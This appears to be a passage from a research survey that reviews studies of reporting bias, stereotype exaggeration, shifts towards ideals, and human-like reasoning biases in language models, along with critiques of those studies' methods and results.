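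A learner that knew the two reporting rates could divide them out and recover the true odds. Counts of "green banana" and "yellow banana" don't reveal those rates, but other sentences give clues. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that only counts neighbouring words would miss these clues, but a more capable one might use them.

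### Do larger models learn the obvious?

Paik and colleagues tested this with colours. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and used the averages as the correct answers. Of these objects, 198 have one typical colour, such as carrots. The book collection confirmed that writers leave out the obvious. They put a colour word directly before about 6% of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20% for objects such as shirts and cars, which can be any colour.

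They then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". For single-colour objects, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books is right 44% of the time. The best language model, RoBERTa, was right 43% of the time, even though Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits a model trained only on text.

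The models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects, and the limit disappeared. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 named the right colour for 82% of single-colour objects, and Google's PaLM for 81%. The smallest GPT-3 got 20% right. Liu and colleagues checked ten of PaLM's errors and found that only one, that picnic baskets are red, was a clear mistake. The other nine came from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was made.

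The two studies reach different conclusions about what text-only training can achieve, but their measurements are compatible. Much larger models did better than word counts, but small ones did not. Liu and colleagues also found that larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to human judgements and slightly further from the counts in books. They couldn't tell whether the large models had inferred the typical colours or had memorised longer passages that state them.

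The worked examples made a large difference. Without them, PaLM scored only 53% on single-colour objects. The examples probably showed the model which kind of frequency the question was about, rather than teaching it the colour of carrots. During pretraining, a model does well if it predicts "green" before "banana" as often as writers put it there. That prediction is correct for text and becomes an error only when someone reads it as a statement about bananas.

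Typical colours may also be an easy case, because nearly everyone agrees on them. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that five models, the newest from 2023, gave to pairs of similar sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently preferred "The nanny tutored the boy" to the unlikely but possible "The boy tutored the nanny". Reporting bias could produce this pattern, since people rarely describe impossible events but like to describe surprising ones.

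*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, February 2026) reached a much less hopeful conclusion than Liu about vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Someone who posts a photo of a cat and a dog seldom writes which one is on the left, how many animals there are, what will happen next or what is absent. Kamath and colleagues searched for such descriptions in LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe where things are in the picture, and another 0.1% describe what is absent.

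They tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that match pictures to captions, with different model sizes and amounts of training data. Increasing either did not improve answers about position or about before and after. It did improve counting, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take an impractical amount of computing. To test negation, they had the models choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown", only one of which was true. The models scored about 12%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not" and so chose captions naming something that was in the picture.

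The "can't" in the title is too strong for this evidence. The scaling curves cover only one family of models. In another, LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy on position from 38% to 62%, though it hardly helped with the other three skills. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position and 97% on before and after, but only 65% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size, better captions or training in reasoning made the difference. The study also includes only models from 2024 or earlier.

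A second experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives stronger evidence of the cause. They had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The captioners could notice what was absent, but normally had no reason to mention it.

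Size may have helped Liu's models more because text conveys colour more often than position or absence. Many sentences about bananas state or imply that they are yellow, so a better learner can extract more from the same text. But if a picture shows a cat on the left and the caption never mentions its position, the model has no words to connect with that part of the picture. Kamath and colleagues add that black shoes and a black horse look alike in colour, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs many more examples to learn what "before" looks like.

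### How a true difference becomes a stereotype

Reporting bias explains why rare things can look common. Stereotypes often have a further feature, which is that they exaggerate a real difference between groups. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, trace this to a ratio that they call representativeness:

P(trait | group) / P(trait | others)

The ratio divides the share of the group with the trait by the share of a comparison group with it. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but people think of the Irish as red-haired because red hair is much rarer elsewhere. Under 2% of people worldwide have it, so the ratio is at least 5. Similarly, people think of Florida's residents as elderly, though only about 17% are over 65 and the largest age group is 19 to 44.

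This ratio is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. It measures how strongly a stranger's red hair suggests that they are Irish. Using it to judge whether an Irish stranger will have red hair confuses the two directions of inference.

Bordalo and colleagues assume that people know the true shares but give extra weight to traits with a high ratio, because these come to mind first. They leave the exact weighting open. One form that they suggest, which *Fairness in representation* (2019) adopts, multiplies each share by its ratio raised to a power ρ. For the Irish, the ratio is 5 for red hair (10%/2%) and about 0.92 for all other colours (90%/98%). With ρ = 1, and after rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, the believed share of redheads is:

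(0.10 × 5) / (0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.92) = 38%

With ρ = 0.5 it would be 21%, and with ρ = 0 it would be the true 10%. The belief also depends on the comparison group. If red hair were equally common in that group, both ratios would be 1 and the exaggeration would disappear. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the comparison group, people's estimates for the original group shifted towards whatever now distinguished it.

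Text can pass on such a belief in two ways. Writers who hold it may state it, and writers who don't may still be more likely to mention hair color when it is red, because red hair is unusual. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, "brown hair" appears only about 1.6 times as often as "red hair", though the ratio among people is far higher.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, looked for this exaggeration in six language models, including GPT-4. They used an American election survey in which Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on scales, mostly from 1 to 7, for topics such as health insurance. The survey also asked people to place each party on the same scales, and Jeoung and colleagues put that question to the models. They described the exaggeration with a number γ:

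predicted position = true average + γ × (true average − other party's true average)

A prediction is accurate if γ is zero and too far from the other party if γ is positive. The average γ was 0.44 for people and higher for all six models, from 0.59 for Llama 3 (8B) to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans average 4.5 on some question and Democrats 3.5, then at these values people would put the Republicans at 4.9, GPT-4 (with a γ of 0.89) at 5.4, and GPT-3.5 at 6.2.

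Part of this may not be an error. The survey asked voters for their own positions but asked the models where "the Republican Party" stands, and a party's leaders and platform may be further from the centre than its voters. People were also asked where the party stands, so comparing their answers with the models' is fairer, but a model could still give more extreme answers because it was trained on more party platforms.

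The evidence that the representativeness ratio causes the exaggeration is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues also measured whether the models' answers shifted towards the positions with the highest ratios. On average most did, but for Republicans in the election survey, GPT-4 showed almost no shift and Llama 2 (70B) moved the other way. Results varied so much between questions that the spread was usually larger than the average. Politics is also a favourable area in which to look for exaggeration, since Bordalo and colleagues report that people clearly exaggerate political differences, while many studies find people's beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate.

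A learner can also exaggerate a pattern without using this ratio. In the cab problem, where 85% of the city's cabs are green, a learner that always answers "green" treats every cab as green. Any system that has to give a single best answer can likewise treat a group's majority as the whole group. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models trained to label images showed more gender bias than their training data. A learner that favours the majority will guess that an Irish person doesn't have red hair, while one that overweights the ratio will guess red hair too often.

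### When a common answer beats the correct one

Frequencies in text can also affect a model's accuracy on tasks in which frequency is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

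McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to:

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor is how common the answer is as text. It shouldn't matter here, because only one answer fits the coded message, so the first factor is zero for every other answer. But a model that decodes imperfectly will leave some probability on wrong answers, and the second factor can then determine which answer it gives. In one test sentence, GPT-4 changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Suppose its decoding of the letters favoured "Annathon" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 1,000 times as common in text. Combining the two factors would then favour the wrong name by 50 to 1.

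This is nearly the reverse of base-rate neglect, since GPT-4 gave a base rate more weight than conclusive evidence. Favouring common text was still sensible given how badly it decoded the cipher, because most messages are ordinary sentences, but it leads to errors on unusual ones.

The same effect complicates tests of reasoning that use famous puzzles. The cab problem and its answer of 41% appear in many books and papers, so a model could give that answer because it is common text. Changing the numbers makes the answer less familiar. For example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the usual conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

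Training a model to reason reduces the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did better than earlier ones on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

o1-preview did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks until McCoy and colleagues made them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote longer hidden reasoning for some rare tasks. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second task took it far more steps.

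These results are from 2024, and current reasoning models are much stronger. These models may make too few mistakes on such tasks for accuracy to reveal any effect, as already happened with o1-preview on the acronym task. A new test would need to use harder tasks or compare how much reasoning the model needs for common and rare answers.

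## How a model learns what counts as normal or right

A language model's training text records both what happens, though unevenly, and what people approve of. For example, people write about how much television others watch and how much they ought to watch, and the model learns from both. The two are hard to separate because people often use the same words for them. "Normal" can mean usual or acceptable, and someone who says "you don't wear that to a funeral" is both describing a custom and enforcing it.

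### Part average, part ideal

Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argued in *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017) that this mixture is present in how people think as well as in the words they use. On their account, someone judging whether a teacher is normal combines what teachers are usually like with what a teacher should be like.

Bear, Knobe and colleagues found a similar mixture of the average and the ideal in 2020 when they asked people for the first number that came to mind on topics such as daily hours of television. For television, people put the average at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and their first numbers averaged 2.87. On 28 of the 39 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average.

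They also ran an experiment with 1,200 people and an invented activity called flubbing. Participants saw 100 amounts of flubbing, each with a grade for how healthy it was. If the grades favoured large or small amounts, the first number that came to mind differed from participants' own estimates of the average. If the grades favoured a middling amount, the two matched. The rule that best fitted the answers was:

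chance that x comes to mind ∝ (how common x is) × e^(value of x)

Suppose the amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and each extra unit adds 0.05 to the value. The numbers that come to mind then follow a bell curve of the same width, centred on 45 + 0.05 × 10² = 50.

Reporting bias has the same form, since it also multiplies a true frequency by a weight. If a language model's answers lean towards the ideal, we therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether the model gives extra weight to what is good or learned from writers who mention recommended amounts more often than actual ones.

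### Asking a model for a number

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues put such questions to GPT-4, first in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024) and then in a longer version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). In separate conversations, they asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. They called this last answer a sample, repeated each question ten times and averaged the results. Their measure of the shift simplifies to:

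shift = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. If the shift is negative, the sample is on the opposite side of the average from the ideal, and if it is above 1, the sample is beyond the ideal. In a run with randomness turned off, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5, which is a shift of (3.5 − 2.5)/(3.5 − 2), or 0.67.

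Of the 36 topics that gave usable answers, 24 had samples on the ideal side of the average. By chance alone, 24 or more would happen about 3% of the time. Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's samples drift towards an ideal, as people's do. The individual answers make this hard to accept:

| Topic | People: average / ideal / first number | GPT-4: average / ideal / first number |
|---|---|---|
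| Hours of television a day | 3.38 / 1.63 / 2.87 | 3.36 / 1.85 / 3.25 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69 / 7.84 / 7.32 | 7.40 / 7.70 / 3.20 |
| Calories a day | 2,226 / 1,900 / 1,859 | 2,400 / 2,000 / 3.70 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 60.6 / 35.4 / 59.1 | 144.1 / 30.0 / 3.05 |
| Students cheating in an exam (%) | 33.0 / 2.2 / 19.5 | 67.3 / 0 / 3.35 |

GPT-4's first number was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 topics. It seems to have taken the request for a spontaneous number literally and picked a small one. An answer of 3.7 calories a day still counts as a shift towards the ideal, with a score of about 6. The ideal is lower than the average for most of these topics, so almost any small number will fall on the ideal side. A program that answered "3" to every question would have been on the ideal side for 26 topics, compared with 24 for GPT-4.

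The longer version has better evidence. It covers 500 topics and drops the request for a spontaneous number, asking simply "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side for 304 of the 444 topics that could be scored, or 68%. Across 14 models, the figure ranged from 54% to 78% and was generally higher for larger models.

Even this result can be explained without appealing to values. With many bad things, a few people are responsible for most of the total. If nine people in ten never cheat on their taxes and the tenth cheats by $5,000, the average is $500 but the most common amount is zero, which is also the ideal. A model that answers with the most common amount would then appear to favour the ideal. Asking for the median as well as the average would help to separate the two explanations.

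The strongest evidence comes from an invented hobby, "glubbing", for which neither explanation works. The prompt listed 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, each with a grade, and described doctors as either recommending as much glubbing as possible or advising against it. When the listed hours averaged 45, GPT-4's samples averaged 46 if doctors recommended glubbing and 31 if they advised against it. When the listed hours averaged 445, its samples averaged 489 and 442. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried six ranges of hours, and the samples averaged higher in all six when doctors recommended glubbing. GPT-4 reported the averages accurately when asked for them, so misreading the numbers does not explain the gap.

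This shows that information about what is good can change a model's answer even when the question isn't about what is good. The model may have treated the grades as a hint about which answer the user wanted, although the shift remained when the prompt included an instruction not to choose a number on the favoured side. Either way, anyone who took the answer as a typical figure would be misled.

GPT-4 was asked to act as a doctor and estimate how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need to recover. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate differed from its own stated average in the direction of the ideal, which was usually a shorter recovery. A hospital that planned discharges from such estimates might send people home too early. However, a few very long recoveries can raise the average above the typical recovery time, so some of this shift may reflect the typical patient.

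The project web page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) advises users to treat a model's samples as "opinions with a moral tilt". That goes further than the evidence, since samples can shift towards what people recommend without the model having any moral opinion. The paper lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a rival explanation for part of the pattern. Models tuned to follow instructions can correctly describe a range of possible answers but fail to draw from it when asked for one answer at a time, because they put too much probability on a few answers. This fits GPT-4's tendency to answer with a number near 3. But the explanation can't account for why the glubbing samples shifted when only the grades and the medical advice changed, or why models without instruction tuning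 also tended to answer on the ideal side in the test of 500 topics.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that GPT-4's ideals differ from people's. The correlation between people's shifts and GPT-4's across topics was −0.02, but that means little if GPT-4 gave nearly the same number every time. The stated ideals are more informative. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 topics, while people's average was zero for only one. For the share of high-school students who drink under age, people's average ideal was 13.7% and GPT-4's was zero. Part of the difference comes from averaging, because a few people who answer 50% will raise the average even if most answer zero. The difference still affects what users receive, since a single model gives millions of people the strict answer.

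### Judging someone who states a base rate

A norm can also affect how a model judges what other people say. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2019), Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that participants used the fact that most surgeons and pilots are men when they estimated probabilities, but called a person who did the same unfair and unintelligent. Vitali and Banaji gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

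In the first task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. The experimenters then tell it that one of them recently performed surgery (the man in some sessions, the woman in others), and it estimates the chance again. It also estimates what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the experimenters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct second answer from the model's own figures. Each model did this task 420 times.

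GPT-4o and Claude both came close to the calculated answers. Before the surgery was mentioned, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude at 67%. Both then shifted their estimates strongly towards whoever had performed the surgery. In at least 99% of sessions they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which made 100% the correct second answer. Claude gave 100% in every session when it estimated these shares first, and typically 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o's answers were somewhat further below 100%.

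In the main experiment, each model worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, did some unrelated tasks, and then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. A "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. The model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. The 348 people in the original study gave median ratings of 3 to 4. Across 840 sessions per model, the median on all four scales was 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude rated the statement 1 for fairness and justness in every session.

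Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human hypocrisy and amplify it, but the models' own figures make Person X wrong. If performing surgery were 30 times as common among doctors as among nurses, the base rate would still make a small difference. In the first task, GPT-4o starts with a 73% probability that the man is the doctor. That probability would rise to 99% if he had operated, while the woman's would rise to 92% if she had, so someone who said the man was more likely to be a doctor would be right. If nurses never perform surgery, both figures are 100%, because anyone who has operated must be a doctor, and "equally likely" is the correct answer. Most people allowed that some nurses perform surgery, so the charge of hypocrisy fits them better than it fits the models.

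The pilot problem has the same difficulty. In more than 95% of sessions, each model said that flight attendants never talk to air traffic control. The models used base rates before they learned who had operated or who had talked to the tower, but Person X's claim was about what remained true afterwards.

A supplementary experiment is a better example of inconsistency. In one scenario, a man and a woman have both put out a fire, and Person X says the man is more likely to be a firefighter. Claude agreed in 61% of 210 sessions, but its median rating of the statement was 2.5 and nearly all its ratings were below neutral, so it must often have condemned a claim it had just accepted. When the man and woman had both carved up a pig, Claude never agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, and its median rating was 1. The base rate should have mattered there, because people other than butchers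 do carve up pigs.

Whether models are harsher than people depends on the model and the test. When Vitali and Banaji gave the surgery scenario without a probability problem first, Claude's ratings were much lower than people's. The effect size was 0.72, on a scale from 0 (neither group tends to rate lower) to 1 (one group always rates lower). For GPT-4o it was 0.04, which could easily be chance. People's median rating was 1.75 in this test and 3 to 4 in the main experiment, while the models' medians hardly changed. Working out their own probabilities first may have made people more lenient, although the two experiments used different participants.

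In another version, the judge could share up to 30 cents with Person X. People typically gave nothing if Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents if Person X had said the two were equally likely. Claude did this every time. GPT-4o nearly always gave 15 cents in both cases, though it rated the first statement poorly.

The low ratings could also reflect a guess about Person X's motives. Someone who makes a point of saying that a male surgeon is more likely to be a doctor may well be prejudiced, and readers can reasonably treat the remark as evidence of that. Vitali and Banaji reply that the models had just made similar judgements. But the models gave estimates because an experimenter asked for them, while Person X may have volunteered the remark. A guess about motives could justify a low rating for fairness but not for accuracy, which depends only on whether the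 statement is true.

### Common, permitted and typical

How common a practice is and whether it is permitted are separate facts. Few men work as nurses, for example, but nobody forbids it. A learner can confuse the two by treating something as acceptable because it is common or as improper because it is rare. GPT-4 could distinguish them when a question specified one or the other. It estimated that 67% of students cheat in an exam and put the ideal share at zero.

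GPT-4 made something like the second mistake in a test that Sivaprasad and colleagues adapted from Bear and Knobe. It read short descriptions of eight kinds of thing, including teachers, grandmothers and hospitals, and rated how average each was, how ideal, and how good an example of its kind. In 39 of 46 cases, the rating for "good example" differed from the rating for "average" in the direction of the rating for "ideal". Ratings for "prototypical example" followed almost the same pattern, though the word "good" in "good example" may have invited a value judgement. One description was of a 55-year-old grandmother who likes parties, casinos and rock concerts and enjoys playing sports with her grandchildren. GPT-4 rated her as less ideal than other grandmothers and as a relatively poor example of one. Sivaprasad and colleagues worry that a model choosing between job applicants might mark down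 unconventional candidates in the same way, but they did not test this.

Person X's statement that "a man is more likely to be a surgeon" is a claim about frequency, but people who write such sentences sometimes mean that surgery is a man's job. A model that has read both uses may respond to the second meaning when a user intends the first. The user is then penalized socially for stating an accurate base rate, which is the other side of Gendler's dilemma. A model that can't distinguish the two meanings will also be poor at helping an employer who wants to know how under-represented women are among surgeons, because answering requires stating the base rate.

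### The pull towards a dominant norm

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models not only learn norms but also pull everything they write towards the dominant one. According to the paper, training text already under-represents minorities, and a model then concentrates its output on the most common patterns in that text and drops many of the rest, a failure known as mode collapse. Developers narrow the output further when they train a model to be safe and helpful. Rios-Sialer applies to models the idea of normativity from queer theory, where it means a force that draws people towards the same few paths in life.

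In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now outdated model, wrote a love story about a nurse many times. When the opening words didn't give the nurse's sex, the story was usually about a woman in a relationship with a man. When they made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Sometimes the model began with a "nurse and his partner" and then changed the plot so that the nurse was a woman.

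Most nurses are women, so a single story about a female nurse is not a mistake. But if a writer always chooses the more likely sex, none of the nurses in their stories will be men, and the collection as a whole will be inaccurate. This would hardly matter with one human author, because other authors choose differently. When millions of people ask the same model for stories, its default can remove male nurses from a large share of new writing.

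This counteracts the reporting bias of the original text, because a model that favours its most likely answer mentions unusual things less often than they happen. The result could be closer to the truth or further from it, depending on which effect is stronger for the topic.

Human raters may strengthen the pull toward conventional stories. Developers use human ratings in training, and *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of the lost variety to raters' systematic preference for text that feels familiar. A model can learn from such ratings that the conventional story is better, even if no rater holds any view about nurses.

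One prompt and one model can illustrate Rios-Sialer's argument but can't show how general the problem is. The paper's warnings that homogenisation could lead to a collapse of knowledge and an erosion of human experience are speculation at this stage. More usefully, the paper proposes that anyone who measures diversity should first say which differences matter. A thousand stories can vary widely in vocabulary and still all have the same kind of couple, which a measure of word choice would miss. Someone therefore has to make a value judgement about what to count.

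### Norms that users want

A model needs to learn norms to be useful. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord about a leaking roof expects it to be polite, describe the leak and threaten no one, without saying so. Someone who asks for a salad recipe wants a good salad, not one chosen at random from all the salads people make. A model that suggests a meeting time should consider when people think it reasonable to meet. People leave these requirements unstated because they take them for granted, just as they don't mention that bananas are yellow, so a model has to learn them from how other people write and behave.

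Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version of their paper that a lean towards the ideal can help if the model's ideals suit the task. Rios-Sialer likewise describes safety training as deliberate homogenisation, in which developers strengthen norms they consider good and suppress dangerous tendencies learned from the training text. For example, few people would want a chatbot to reproduce the full variety of human responses to a request for help poisoning someone.

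This objection is decisive against removing norms altogether, but the errors in the medical test are still unjustified. Someone who asks for a salad recipe wants a recommendation, which should reflect an ideal, but a hospital that asks for a recovery time wants an estimate, which an ideal would distort. Madva's standard for stereotypes, that they should come to mind only when relevant, applies here too. A model that met this standard would still represent the quick recovery doctors hope for, but it would give the hospital the longer time that patients usually need.

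Many requests don't make clear which kind of answer the user wants. "How long should I wait before replying to a job offer?" could be about what applicants usually do, what employers will tolerate or what would be courteous. A model can give all three answers if they differ, or ask which one the user means. Deciding whose idea of courtesy to use is harder. The model can't rely only on how often a view appears in its training text, because the most common view may not be the user's and may not be a good one.

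## Which human reasoning errors models show

Language models have made most of the human reasoning errors that researchers have tested them for, but newer models make fewer. By 2024 the best models answered most textbook questions about probability correctly, although many of their choices between gambles still resembled people's. Anchoring has persisted longer, and results on framing are mixed.

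### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave classic psychology problems to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They found several human-like errors, according to Kraishan. One was the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination. Like most people, GPT-3 judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

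In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors found in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. If the problems were as famous as the cab problem or the Linda problem, this is only weak evidence of better reasoning, because a model could answer from memory.

### When beliefs interfere with logic

A fairer test uses new problems whose answers depend only on logic. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues wrote such problems for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022). They were looking for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These two arguments are adapted from their paper:

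- All students read. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students read. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might all be non-students. People often accept the first and reject the second. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

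Dasgupta and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They kept the form of each argument but changed its subject, so that the conclusion agreed with common knowledge (all guns are dangerous), contradicted it (all dangerous things are guns) or used invented words. Chinchilla tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable and invalid if it wasn't, whatever the argument's form. It also tended to accept arguments made of invented words, so it seems to have called arguments valid unless the conclusion looked false.

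Another of their tests used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7. Even mathematics students and professional mathematicians get the task right less than half the time. But the vast majority of people succeed when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Chinchilla also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

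Belief bias is a misuse of background knowledge. Knowing that students are rarely professors helps you judge whether a conclusion about them is true, but not whether it follows from the premises. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it decoded a cipher into a common name instead of the correct one. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that users may find such errors hard to spot, because the errors reflect the users' own biases.

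These effects have not disappeared. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) had 142 people and 46 models choose the more likely ending for short everyday scenes. In one, a pot of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the soup gets colder, but people and models often chose warmer, though both did well when the soup was on the stove. People were right 71% of the time overall. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, was right 61% of the time and had the error pattern closest to theirs. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across question types.

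Stronger models were more accurate than people and resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 87%. Resembling people on these questions is therefore partly a sign of limited ability. Studdiford and Lupyan traced most of the resemblance to neurons that respond to what a scene is about rather than to its causal structure.

### Two large batteries

Malberg and colleagues tested the widest range of biases, 30 that management publications often mention. They wrote a pair of prompts for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management scenarios. They made five versions of each combination of bias and scenario, for a total of 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that might have affected the result.

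The 20 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were mostly biased in the same direction as people. The average score was +0.41 for framing, +0.39 for anchoring, and +0.33 for both loss aversion (giving more weight to losses than to equal gains) and hindsight bias. The highest was +0.54 for information bias, which is seeking information that can't affect the decision. On average, the models strongly reversed two human biases, preferring change where people tend to keep the status quo or hold on to losing investments.

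Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's capability and how biased it was. This may be partly because their overall measure averages the size of the scores and ignores their direction, so inconsistent answers raise it as well as biased ones. A program that chose options at random scored 0.54, higher than any of the models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. But its average score on each individual bias was close to zero, as it should be. The averages for individual biases are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

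Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested fewer biases on more models. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates covering eight biases, and collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The share also varied widely from one bias to another. For o4-mini, it was 6% on framing and 28% each on anchoring and representativeness, which is judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype.

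Larger models gave fewer biased answers in this study, with most of the improvement coming below 32 billion parameters. Some of that improvement probably reflects general competence. Knipper and colleagues count biased answers without comparing them to a control prompt, so guessing can look like bias. In one example, people laugh as you enter a room, and you must say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model guessing at random would appear biased two-thirds of the time.

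The answer key is also debatable in places. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in smart clothes, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues treat both people as equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so under Bayes' rule the clothes are evidence of who does which job.

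Adding detail to the prompt cut the share of answers showing availability bias from 28% to 13%. But it raised overattribution, which is blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, from 33% to as much as 48%.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as which gamble to take, and ten were about beliefs, such as how probable something is. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither, and found a pattern that averaging over many biases would hide.

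In the first part of one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second part, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both parts.

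| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus all avoided the conjunction fallacy in every run. On the question testing base-rate neglect, every model except Claude 3 Opus answered rationally every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, but only 10% of its answers were the usual human mistake. On anchoring, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always resisted the anchor, Llama 3 70B never did, and Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like answer 57% of the time.

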